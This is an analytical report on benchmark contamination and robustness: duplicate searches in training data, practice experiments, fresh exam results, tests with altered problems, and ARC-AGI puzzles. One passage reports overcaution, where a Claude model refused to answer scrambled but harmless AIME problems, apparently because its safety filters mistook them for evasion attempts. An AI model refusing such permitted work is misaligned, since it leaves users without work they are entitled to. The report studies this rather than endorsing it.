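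Reddy and Karmakar's main figure, 72.5% of questions, is much higher but is much weaker evidence. It also counts answers that share half the hidden option's words, and cases where the model supplied one missing word from the question. People can often guess a missing word from the rest of a sentence. One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, never reproduced an option or a word exactly. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as an unusual kind of memory, but the model also got only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions right in their tests, barely better than guessing, so a fault in the set-up is more likely. A web search for the same 513 questions flagged only 13.8% of them.

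Searching by meaning does better than matching text, if the training data is available. A program turns each text into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists a and b is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction score 1.

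Such a search was possible for Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded a random 1% of the text from its main training (pretraining) and all the data from its later training, about 260 gigabytes in total. For each test problem, they had a language model judge whether the closest matches were real duplicates. This check was needed because only 60–85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates.

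The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of 468 Codeforces problems and for every MBPP exercise. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have one. The Codeforces figure was 28.4% when the researchers checked only the closest match, so the result depends heavily on how many matches they checked.

They call 75.9% a lower bound because they saw only a hundredth of the pretraining text and their judge missed some duplicates that people spotted. But wrongly accepted matches could also inflate the figure, since a problem counts as duplicated if any one of its 100 closest matches passes. If the procedure wrongly passed one non-duplicate in 100, and the errors were independent, about 63% of problems with no real duplicate would still be counted. In a hand check of 190 pairs, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. A second, stronger model then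 reviewed the accepted pairs, which must have helped, but the true share could still be well below or well above 76%.

### What practice on duplicates does to a score

A duplicate in the training data may not raise a model's score, so Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect. They split three benchmarks in half and gave the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 extra training on duplicates of one half, the "seen" items. They then tested it on the original problems from both halves and on a related benchmark. One of the three benchmarks, MuSR, consists of long murder mysteries with two suspects. A program builds each mystery from a tree of clues, which made it easy to write a new story around the same logic.

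| Benchmark and extra training | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
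| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

The model improved by more than 20 points on MuSR mysteries whose duplicates it had never seen, and the gain was no larger on those whose duplicates it had seen. Its score on a different set of detective puzzles barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning improvement on unseen items of the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks.

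For the unseen half, the training items were other MuSR mysteries, so the model gained from practising the type of puzzle. Seeing a reworded version of a particular mystery gave it no extra benefit. The training examples also included step-by-step solutions by a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the trained model improved more when a better model wrote the solutions.

The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles barely changed accuracy, and training on a version that combined three kinds of disguise lowered it by more than eight points. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, by nearly 12 points, so the gain wasn't limited to MBPP. Of the three benchmarks, MBPP is the closest to Codeforces. The researchers searched for duplicates of Codeforces problems but never trained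 a model on them, so nobody knows how much those duplicates would change a model's rating.

The related benchmarks were also poor checks. Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the detective puzzles before the extra training, and a model at that level could improve somewhat at detective reasoning without scoring higher. The check for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic grids.

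A second experiment tried to include duplicates at a realistic rate. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for an MBPP exercise were real duplicates, or about four in every 10,000 training examples. The researchers therefore took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 with disguised versions of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each mystery. Olmo 3 and two Qwen models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than models trained without the duplicates.

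The Olmo result is fragile because there was no difference on the unseen mysteries halfway through training, and part of the final gap came from the comparison model getting worse. The Qwen results are firmer. However, the rate of duplicates comes from beginners' Python exercises, which are common online, and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. Because the training set included duplicates of every seen mystery at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of it. The experiment shows that a modest amount of practice on a format can add 10 points in a small model. Leading models have probably had a great deal of practice on AIME-style and GPQA-style questions, but the amount is unknown.

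Exact copies of test problems in the training text can also raise scores on those problems without helping on altered versions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of tiny models from scratch, with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test in their training text. The test has 5,000 competition problems, and the models had to write out solutions. With ten copies or fewer, they scored about the same as models that had seen none. Scores jumped at around 100 copies, but fell back to roughly zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

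Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the gains were memorisation. That is clearly right for these models, but even the largest had only 344 million parameters and couldn't do competition mathematics with or without contamination. The models had no mathematical ability to build on, so the experiment can't show whether a capable model would learn a method from copies of the test problems, as Olmo 3 seems to have done with murder mysteries.

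They also found that recitation breaks down if the model strays from the memorised text, which happens more often when the solution is long or the sampling is more random. With 316 copies in training, increasing the randomness cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on those of about 400. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, so they are unlikely to be reciting whole solutions. They could still remember just the answer, which is a single letter on GPQA and a number of at most three digits on the AIME.

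### New exam papers

Balunovic and colleagues built MathArena to run models on new mathematics competitions as soon as the problems came out. To see whether older scores were inflated, they compared each model's results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using the distribution of human scores to adjust for differences in difficulty. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than their 2025 results would predict, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored nearly 60 points higher. The gap was much smaller for a less famous competition, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which would be expected if public copies of the AIME had inflated the scores.

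Many models' scores on the 2024 exam are therefore probably somewhat inflated, but the best models also did well on the 2025 papers. A few days after the first of these, Lemmata's *ai did well on the 2025 aime* (2025) judged that the top models' results were in line with those on the 2024 exam, which eased Lemmata's worries about contamination. OpenAI's o1, released before the 2025 exam, averaged 81.7% across the two new papers. OpenAI had reported 74.4% for a single attempt at the 2024 problems. The settings may have differed, but a model that depended on leaked answers should have done worse on the new papers.

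The smaller o3-mini, also released before the exam, scored 86.7% at its highest setting, while the top 1% of human entrants scored 84.4%. On the new HMMT, it scored 67.5% and the top 1% of human entrants scored 66.8%. The full o3 model, which OpenAI released after both competitions, scored 89.2% on the exam and 77.5% on the HMMT.

*Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (Mahdavi, 2025) tests models on problems from dated posts in an olympiad forum. The models did significantly worse on newer problems, which suggests that some of the older ones were in their training data. However, scores would also be lower on newer problems if the forum's problems had become harder over time.

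In early 2025, models that did well on problems marked only on the final answer were still bad at proofs, where graders mark the whole argument and remembering the final answer earns little credit. The best model available before the 2025 US mathematical olympiad scored just under 5% on it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 olympiad and 97% on both the 2026 AIME and HMMT. GPT-5.5 came out a month or two after those exams, so copies of the problems could in principle have been in its training data.

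The same project has a cleaner result from the December 2025 Putnam, a competition for American undergraduates. The researchers ran systems available at the time and submitted the solutions to the official graders. A system built on DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale model scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three contestants. Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced full marks on that month's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026) adds that companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and that just seven of the 666 contestants got full marks.

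Using new exams rules out copies of the official problems and solutions in the training data, but not semantic duplicates, because people who set exams reuse ideas, sometimes without knowing it. The eight AIME problems that closely resemble problems online are examples, and the search may have missed others.

### New programming contests

The most detailed test of programming on fresh problems is *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which collected 584 contest problems as they appeared, before anyone had posted solutions. With one attempt per problem and no tools, the best model, o4-mini, solved 83% of the easy problems, 53% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Its rating was 2116, far below the 2700 or more that developers reported. Old problems in the training data may not explain the gap, because the higher ratings also came from using tools or many attempts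 per problem.

Medal-winning programmers sorted the problems by what made them difficult. Some mainly require knowledge, such as a standard data structure that contestants often have ready as a block of code. Others depend on one short observation, after which the program takes only a few lines. In one game about colouring cells, the solver has to calculate small cases and notice that the values repeat every 34 steps. Most models' ratings fell below 1500 on the types of problem that depend on such observations, well below their ratings on knowledge-heavy types. People's ratings varied less across types.

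That was good evidence that practised techniques accounted for much of the models' success, and it fits the finding that easier Codeforces problems have more duplicates. But the models were from the first half of 2025. Their score of zero on hard problems is out of date, since OpenAI's system solved every problem at the 2026 AtCoder final.

Tests of a model at different stages of training give some idea of how much practice contributes. Ginsburg reports scores on the 2025 informatics olympiad for a smaller model from the project that produced the 2026 winning system. It first scored 130 out of 600, then 291 after training on worked solutions to contest problems, followed by reinforcement learning. When it could also write many solutions, test them and revise them, it scored 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. Practice on similar problems therefore added 161 points, and the search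 for better solutions added 177.

The larger system beat the human winner at the 2026 contest, where the problems were too new to be in the system's training data. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms the human winner's score.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

OpenAI has access to part of FrontierMath, which is used to test its models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28 of the tier's 48 private problems, while Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. In two runs between them, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that OpenAI hadn't seen (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%).

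If access made no difference, five or more of the eight would fall in the held-out group by chance about 18% of the time. If access tripled the odds of solving a problem, that would happen only about 1% of the time. Eight problems are too few to rule out a small advantage from access, but the split makes a large one unlikely.

GPT-6 Astra's later score is stronger evidence against memorised solutions. It solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected tier. Unless OpenAI had gained access to more of the problems by then, the model failed at most one that OpenAI had never seen.

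A held-out comparison can miss the effect of training on similar problems, though. On MuSR, practice on one half of the benchmark helped just as much with the other half. If OpenAI had trained on problems resembling the 28, scores on both groups could have risen together, and the comparison would not have revealed it. But OpenAI agreed not to train on the material. FrontierMath's problems also come from many branches of mathematics, so practice on one should help less with the next than it does with MuSR's murder mysteries, which a single program generated.

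### How much of a score overlap can explain

Suppose that 76% of a benchmark's items have semantic duplicates in the training data. A model gets 95% of those right and scores 90% overall. (Only the 76% resembles a measured figure; the others are invented.) The overall score is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = (share with duplicates × accuracy on them) + (share without × accuracy on the rest)

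0.90 = (0.76 × 0.95) + (0.24 × accuracy on the rest)

The first product is 0.722, which leaves 0.178 for the other 24% of items. Dividing 0.178 by 0.24 gives an accuracy of about 74% on those items. A reader might take this as the model's accuracy on problems it hasn't met in any form.

If generalisation is shallow, the model's score on items without duplicates in its training data would overstate its ability on new kinds of problem. The model has still practised the format and typical methods of those items on duplicates of the others. If this practice added 10 points, as it did on MuSR, the model would have scored 64% on those items without it, and it would lose the 10 points on a different kind of test.

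The same calculation can also overstate the effect of overlap. Items with duplicates tend to be easier, at least on Codeforces, so a model would do better on them even if it had never seen the duplicates. Some of the 21-point gap between 95% and 74% therefore comes from the difference in difficulty.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.7% on the 2025 AIME, equivalent to 26 of the 30 problems. Near-copies have been found for eight of the 30. Even if o3-mini got all eight right purely from memory, it solved 18 of the other 22, or 82%. The known near-copies can therefore account for only about five points of its score.

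Duplicates in the training text aren't enough for a high score. Olmo 3's data contained a semantic duplicate of every MBPP exercise, but the model still got only 46% of them right before further training. OpenAI reportedly built o1 on the same base model as GPT-4o, so the two learned from much the same text. On the 2025 AIME, GPT-4o scored 11.7% and o1 scored 81.7%. Similar problems in that shared text can't explain the 70-point gap, so most of it must come from o1's later training. That training may have included thousands of similar problems, but not the 2025 AIME problems themselves.

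Leaked or near-copied problems can thus explain some of the scores on old AIME papers, particularly for weaker models, and perhaps some of the success on easier Codeforces problems. They can't explain the results on new exams and live contests, where the best models now match or beat the best people. Those results count against the sceptical claim that high scores come from recalled answers, but do little against the claim that they come from practice on similar types of problem, because new competition problems can usually be solved with known methods. Searching for duplicates can't settle that second claim, because if a duplicate is any training text that supplies the key insight, nearly every exam problem may have one in a large enough collection.

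Of the four benchmarks, GPQA is the one where it is least clear how much of the score comes from problems like those in training. Its questions and answers have been public since 2023, it has no new yearly edition or live contest, and Spiesberger and colleagues didn't include it in their search.

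## What happens when familiar problems are altered

Perturbation tests help show how a model uses near-copies of test problems in its training data, which finding the copies can't do alone. Researchers alter problems that a model can solve and measure how far its accuracy falls. Changing the numbers tests whether the model remembers only the answer, while other changes test whether it keeps using its usual method when that method no longer works.

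GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems, includes one in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The total is 48 + 24 = 72. The table shows four altered versions of this problem. The version with new numbers comes from Barker, Lakha and colleagues' *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026), and the other three are only illustrations.

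| Alteration | Altered problem | Answer | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | She sells 30 clips in April and a fifth as many in May. How many altogether? | 36 | 72, the remembered answer |
| Irrelevant clause | She sells 48 in April and half as many in May, but five of the May clips are smaller than usual. How many altogether? | 72 | 67, from subtracting the five |
| Changed condition | 48 friends buy a clip each in April, and half of them buy another in May. How many friends buy clips? | 48 | 72, from adding the two months |
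| Combined methods | She sells 48 in April and half as many in May. If she picks two of the sales at random, what is the chance that both were in the same month? | 39/71 | Finding the total but miscounting the pairs |

A school textbook may well contain that last combination. To be sure a combination is new to a model, researchers have to control its training data.

### New numbers

The best-known test of this kind is Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It tested 25 models, mostly small open ones but also GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. Accuracy was lower on the new versions, although the drop was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. The researchers suggested that models try to reproduce reasoning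 steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

The statistics don't support such a broad conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. Adjusting for this removed the significant effect in four of the eight. They found only two models whose results had no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

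A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since 100 original problems are too few to detect a change of a point or two in one model. Arithmetic may not be the whole explanation. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that letting a model run code repeatedly made it no more robust on 1,000 of these problems than having it reason in words.

Results for later models conflict. *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Gemma-3-27b scored about 90% on the altered problems and similarly on the originals. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) found that scores dropped for every model it tested.

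Barker and colleagues automated the process in 2026. A language model writes a formula for the problem, such as April's sales plus half of April's sales. A program checks that the formula gives the original answer, then puts in new numbers and calculates the new answer. The language model lists the words to change, and the program changes them. The researchers kept the numbers small and started only from problems that the open model GPT-OSS had solved.

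| Model | Original GSM8K problems | Altered problems | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 points |
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 points |

The reported drops for Gemma4 and DeepSeek-R1 are too large, because Barker and colleagues measured all three models from 100% and only GPT-OSS had solved every source problem. Gemma4 solved 1,627 of the 2,000 originals, so it solved at most 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS got right. If the 732 problems that passed the checks were typical of those 1,885, Gemma4's real drop was at most 12 points and DeepSeek-R1's at most seven. GPT-OSS's drop may also be slightly overstated, because it might have missed a few of the originals on a second try.

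Some answers may also have been counted as failures because they were cut off or the marking program couldn't read them. On two sets of shorter, more regular problems, the reported drops ranged from zero to 3.4 points. Changing only the numbers therefore seems to lower mid-sized open models' scores modestly, mostly on wordier problems. The researchers didn't test any leading commercial models.

### Irrelevant details

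Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops in accuracy when they added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The small model Phi-3-mini had the largest drop, more than 65%, and o1-preview also did significantly worse. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause often didn't help.

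Models reason less accurately as more irrelevant details are added to a problem. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) found that Grok-3-Beta reasoned correctly on 43% of five-step problems with one irrelevant detail and 19% with fifteen. The effect grew faster on problems that needed more steps.

The most detailed study of newer models, *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026), uses a graduate economics exam. Akimitsu wrote 60 microeconomics problems with one correct answer each, and a second version of each that added an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. Thirty-eight models answered every version several times, giving about 45,000 marked responses. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

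The effect varied between models, from a loss of 27.3 points to essentially no change for Claude Sonnet 4, which gained 0.2. Qwen3.7 Max had the highest overall accuracy, 79%, and was among the least affected. But accuracy without the passage didn't predict how much a model would lose, and losses among the strongest models ranged from 2 to 23 points.

| Models | Without the passage | With the passage | Drop | Share of correct answers lost |
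|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason by default (17 models) | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 points | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default (16) | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 points | 23% |
| No reasoning mode (5) | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 points | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because the three drops in points are too close to tell apart. But the models that reasoned lost a smaller share of the answers they would otherwise get right, about half the share lost by models with no reasoning mode. Akimitsu ran every model in its default mode, so GPT-5.5 reasoned before answering but Claude Opus 4.7 didn't. Claude's result is therefore weak evidence of what it can do at full effort.

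The models' written explanations rarely revealed the failure. Their answers followed from their written reasoning about as often with the passage as without it, but that reasoning was correct 46% of the time with the passage, compared with 58% without it. The models also rated the problems slightly easier with the passage, though this difference could be due to chance.

Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check that each passage is irrelevant. No people took the exam, so nobody knows how many points economics students would have lost.

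### A condition that defeats the usual method

A harder test is to change a problem slightly so that it still looks familiar but the standard solution no longer works. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo et al., 2025), 12 PhD students changed 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, in this way. They also wrote a second version of each problem that the original method could still solve.

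In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The task is to find the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups of three are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give talks in a set order, and the first and third speakers must each sit next to the second. The second speaker must therefore sit in the middle, which happens in a third of the consecutive cases, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In some of the others, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

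All 18 models did worse when the usual method failed. These five are among the stronger ones:

| Model | Original | Usual method works | Usual method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The three reasoning models handled the easier alterations almost perfectly, so they hadn't just memorised answers. But part of their drop on the harder alterations was due to difficulty rather than habit, because the PhD students were told to write problems that needed deeper understanding and harder skills, which anyone would find harder.

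Huang and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by reading 20 of o1-mini's mistakes on altered problems whose easier versions it had solved. They attributed about 40% of these mistakes to the model misapplying a method it had memorized from the original problem. The model solved the easier version but failed the altered one for about a fifth of the benchmark's problems, so misapplied methods would account for roughly eight of the 16 points it lost. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 mistakes.

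Half of a 16-point drop is a real weakness, the one sceptics predicted. But o1-mini solved more than three-quarters of these altered problems, and a model that could only repeat a problem's usual solution would have failed nearly all of them. So o1-mini must at least have been able to choose a different method when the familiar one didn't fit.

### Altered versions of the four tests

Of the four tests used in o3's announcement, the AIME has the best published study of altered problems on 2026 models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled the text of the 2024 and 2025 problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed the order of the words, mixed two problems together, or wrote the text in a zigzag on a grid. They told the model the rule when a scramble needed decoding.

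Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, but mostly because the model refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. The worst open model's accuracy fell by 54%. Layout mattered even for Gemini, which scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along rows and 65% when it ran up and down columns.

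The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini show that these models don't need the usual wording to succeed. They may still be relying on memory, because a model could decode a problem and then recall the answer. The large drops don't necessarily show weakness in mathematics, since a model can fail to decode the problem and never reach the mathematics.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) alters olympiad-style problems in more ordinary ways, such as renaming variables, adding distractions or moving the same mathematics to another setting. It gives examples of leading models doing worse on the altered versions. These examples show that such failures happen, but not how often.

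Nobody appears to have published a study that tests the leading models of 2026 on altered GPQA or Codeforces problems. For GPT-6 Astra and the Claude Fable models, even results on altered AIME problems seem to be missing.

### New combinations and larger puzzles

*OMEGA* (2025) generates problems from templates, which makes it possible to train a model on two skills separately and then test it on problems that need both. It also tests harder problems of a practised type, and problems that need a different approach from the practised one. Training helped the Qwen models on the harder problems. It helped much less with new combinations, and hardly at all when the models needed a new approach. This is close to what the middle view predicts, though the models were small and the extra training was narrow.

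*A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (Davis, 2025) is a less formal test by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who calls himself a notorious AI sceptic. He wrote or collected problems that used school and early university mathematics but were "a little off the beaten track". OpenAI's o4-mini scored about 83% with web search and 65% without, while o3 scored between 68% and 78%. Davis guessed that a capable mathematics student would get 80–90%, but he did not test this on any students. Most of the models' errors were ones a person might make. In one problem, all three versions missed the difference between a satellite being directly above a line of latitude and being in the flat plane that contains it.

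*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), from some of the same Apple researchers as GSM-Symbolic, made puzzles larger instead of changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, where the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time, the researchers added disks. They compared reasoning models with ordinary versions, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero, which the researchers took as a sign of fundamental limits.

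A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the test confused reasoning with typing. Some answers ran into limits on how much a model can write, and some of the puzzles had no solution. The reply also argued that the length of a solution is a poor guide to its difficulty. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks, but the same simple rule produces them all. Even a solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete ten disks without a mistake only 36% of the time:

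0.999^1,023 ≈ 0.36

A model that had to write out all 32,767 moves of the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would almost never succeed, and a person would have the same trouble. Asking for a program that prints the moves would better test whether the solver understands the puzzle. These objections explain part of the collapse, but they wouldn't explain a failure on a solvable puzzle with a short solution.

Published reruns of MATH-Perturb, OMEGA or the Apple puzzles on the strongest current models are hard to find, so it isn't known whether those drops persist.

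### Trick questions

Some models advise walking to the car wash, even though the car has to go too. This mistake resembles the one in the round-table problem, because in both cases a familiar question includes an easily missed condition that changes the answer. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave another example, a GSM8K problem that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly got wrong. People get it wrong too, and Epoch suspects that the problem's author didn't intend it as a trick. Epoch compares such errors to human cognitive biases, since both often come from not thinking carefully enough about the question.

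Models have nearly matched the average person on SimpleBench, the collection of trick questions. This is good evidence that they are not uniquely easy to trick, at least with short text questions. But the average person is a much lower standard than the experts on GPQA, and a model that matches the average may still miss questions that most people find obvious. A later correct answer to a famous example, such as the car-wash question, also proves little, because developers may have trained the model on it.

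### Would people do any better?

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, treats drops on altered problems as a lack of robustness, and mentions overfitting to public datasets as one possible cause. That is a weaker claim than that models can't reason, and the evidence supports it better. To show a weakness that people don't share, researchers would have to give both the same original and altered problems and compare the drops:

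extra drop = (model's accuracy before − after) − (people's accuracy before − after)

The models Akimitsu tested lost 12.3 points. If economics students lost ten points when given the same passages, the models' drop would be only 2.3 points larger than theirs, but if the students lost one point, it would be 11.3 points larger. Students might lose quite a lot, because exam questions seldom contain useless facts and students learn to look for a use for each one. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they wouldn't expect the scores of a pupil who understood the mathematics to vary so much when only the names changed. That is plausible for names, but they didn't test any pupils.

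*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) directly compares people and models on everyday questions about cause and effect, such as what happens when someone turns on a stove. When the researchers changed one word so that the correct answer changed, people and models failed in similar ways. People's accuracy was fairly low, but their errors were too consistent to be guesses. For 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format, one small model, Gemma-4-12b, matched individual participants' answers as closely as the participants matched themselves.

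The participants made errors of this kind too, so the errors alone don't prove that models don't reason. But questions about stoves are very different from competition mathematics, where a trained person might notice a changed condition that a model misses. Researchers could test this by giving olympiad contestants and current models pairs of problems like those in MATH-Perturb. They would need to write new pairs, because the existing ones date from early 2025 and may be in newer models' training data.

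## Puzzles and games with unfamiliar rules

To test models on new types of task rather than altered competition problems, researchers use puzzles and games in which the player has to work out the rules. They have also tested people on several of these.

### ARC-AGI puzzles and their hidden sets

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet released in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A single rule, such as "fill each enclosed area with yellow", turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and containment, so specialist knowledge doesn't help. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but often combines several rules in one puzzle. People take an average of about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle,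 according to ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public, but the average tester solved only about 60% of them.

ARC Prize publishes some puzzles for practice and keeps others hidden. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set because those models run on the servers of their developers, who could in principle record the puzzles. Competition entries run offline on a fully private set.

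The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes a simple way for a developer to prepare a model even for hidden puzzles. The model generates puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of repetitions, there are few kinds of puzzle that the model hasn't trained on.

ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened with leading models, deliberately or not. Its evidence is written reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. This shows that the model had been exposed to ARC material, but it is weaker evidence of heavy practice, because the codes had been in public files for years.

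### From o3 to the end of ARC-AGI-2

In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. The cheaper setting took six samples and cost about $26 per puzzle, while the other took 1,024 samples and cost about $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) estimates that paying a person would cost roughly $5 a puzzle.

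OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training, so it didn't know how much the training had helped. Chollet still called the result a genuine breakthrough, since enlarging the earlier GPT models hadn't brought their scores close to o3's. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible chains of written reasoning. But a large pool of small competition programs could by then score 81% on the private puzzles, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 didn't require anything like general intelligence.

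The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version. It scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium setting and about 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with heavy computation. The average person also found the new puzzles harder, but could still solve most of them. The model's score fell far more than people's did, even though the puzzle format was the same.

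That gap didn't last. The winning entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, from a team at Nvidia, scored 24%. It used a small model trained first on artificial puzzles and then on the examples in each test puzzle before answering. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen's system had scored 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms that Chen's score came from the hidden puzzles.

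The competition results are poor evidence of general ability, because the entrants built their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-2. Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is about 12 times the released o3's score, though the model is far too small to have o3's general knowledge. A developer could therefore do much better than o3 on this test without making a model that was good at much else.

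### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

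The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and similarities to existing games. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. ARC Prize made the private games harder and based them mostly on different mechanics, because it had concluded that the earlier hidden puzzles were too much like the public ones.

Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, it ranked the people who completed that level by how many actions they took and used the middle one as the baseline (or the slower of the middle two). A model's score on a level is then:

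level score = (baseline actions / model's actions)²

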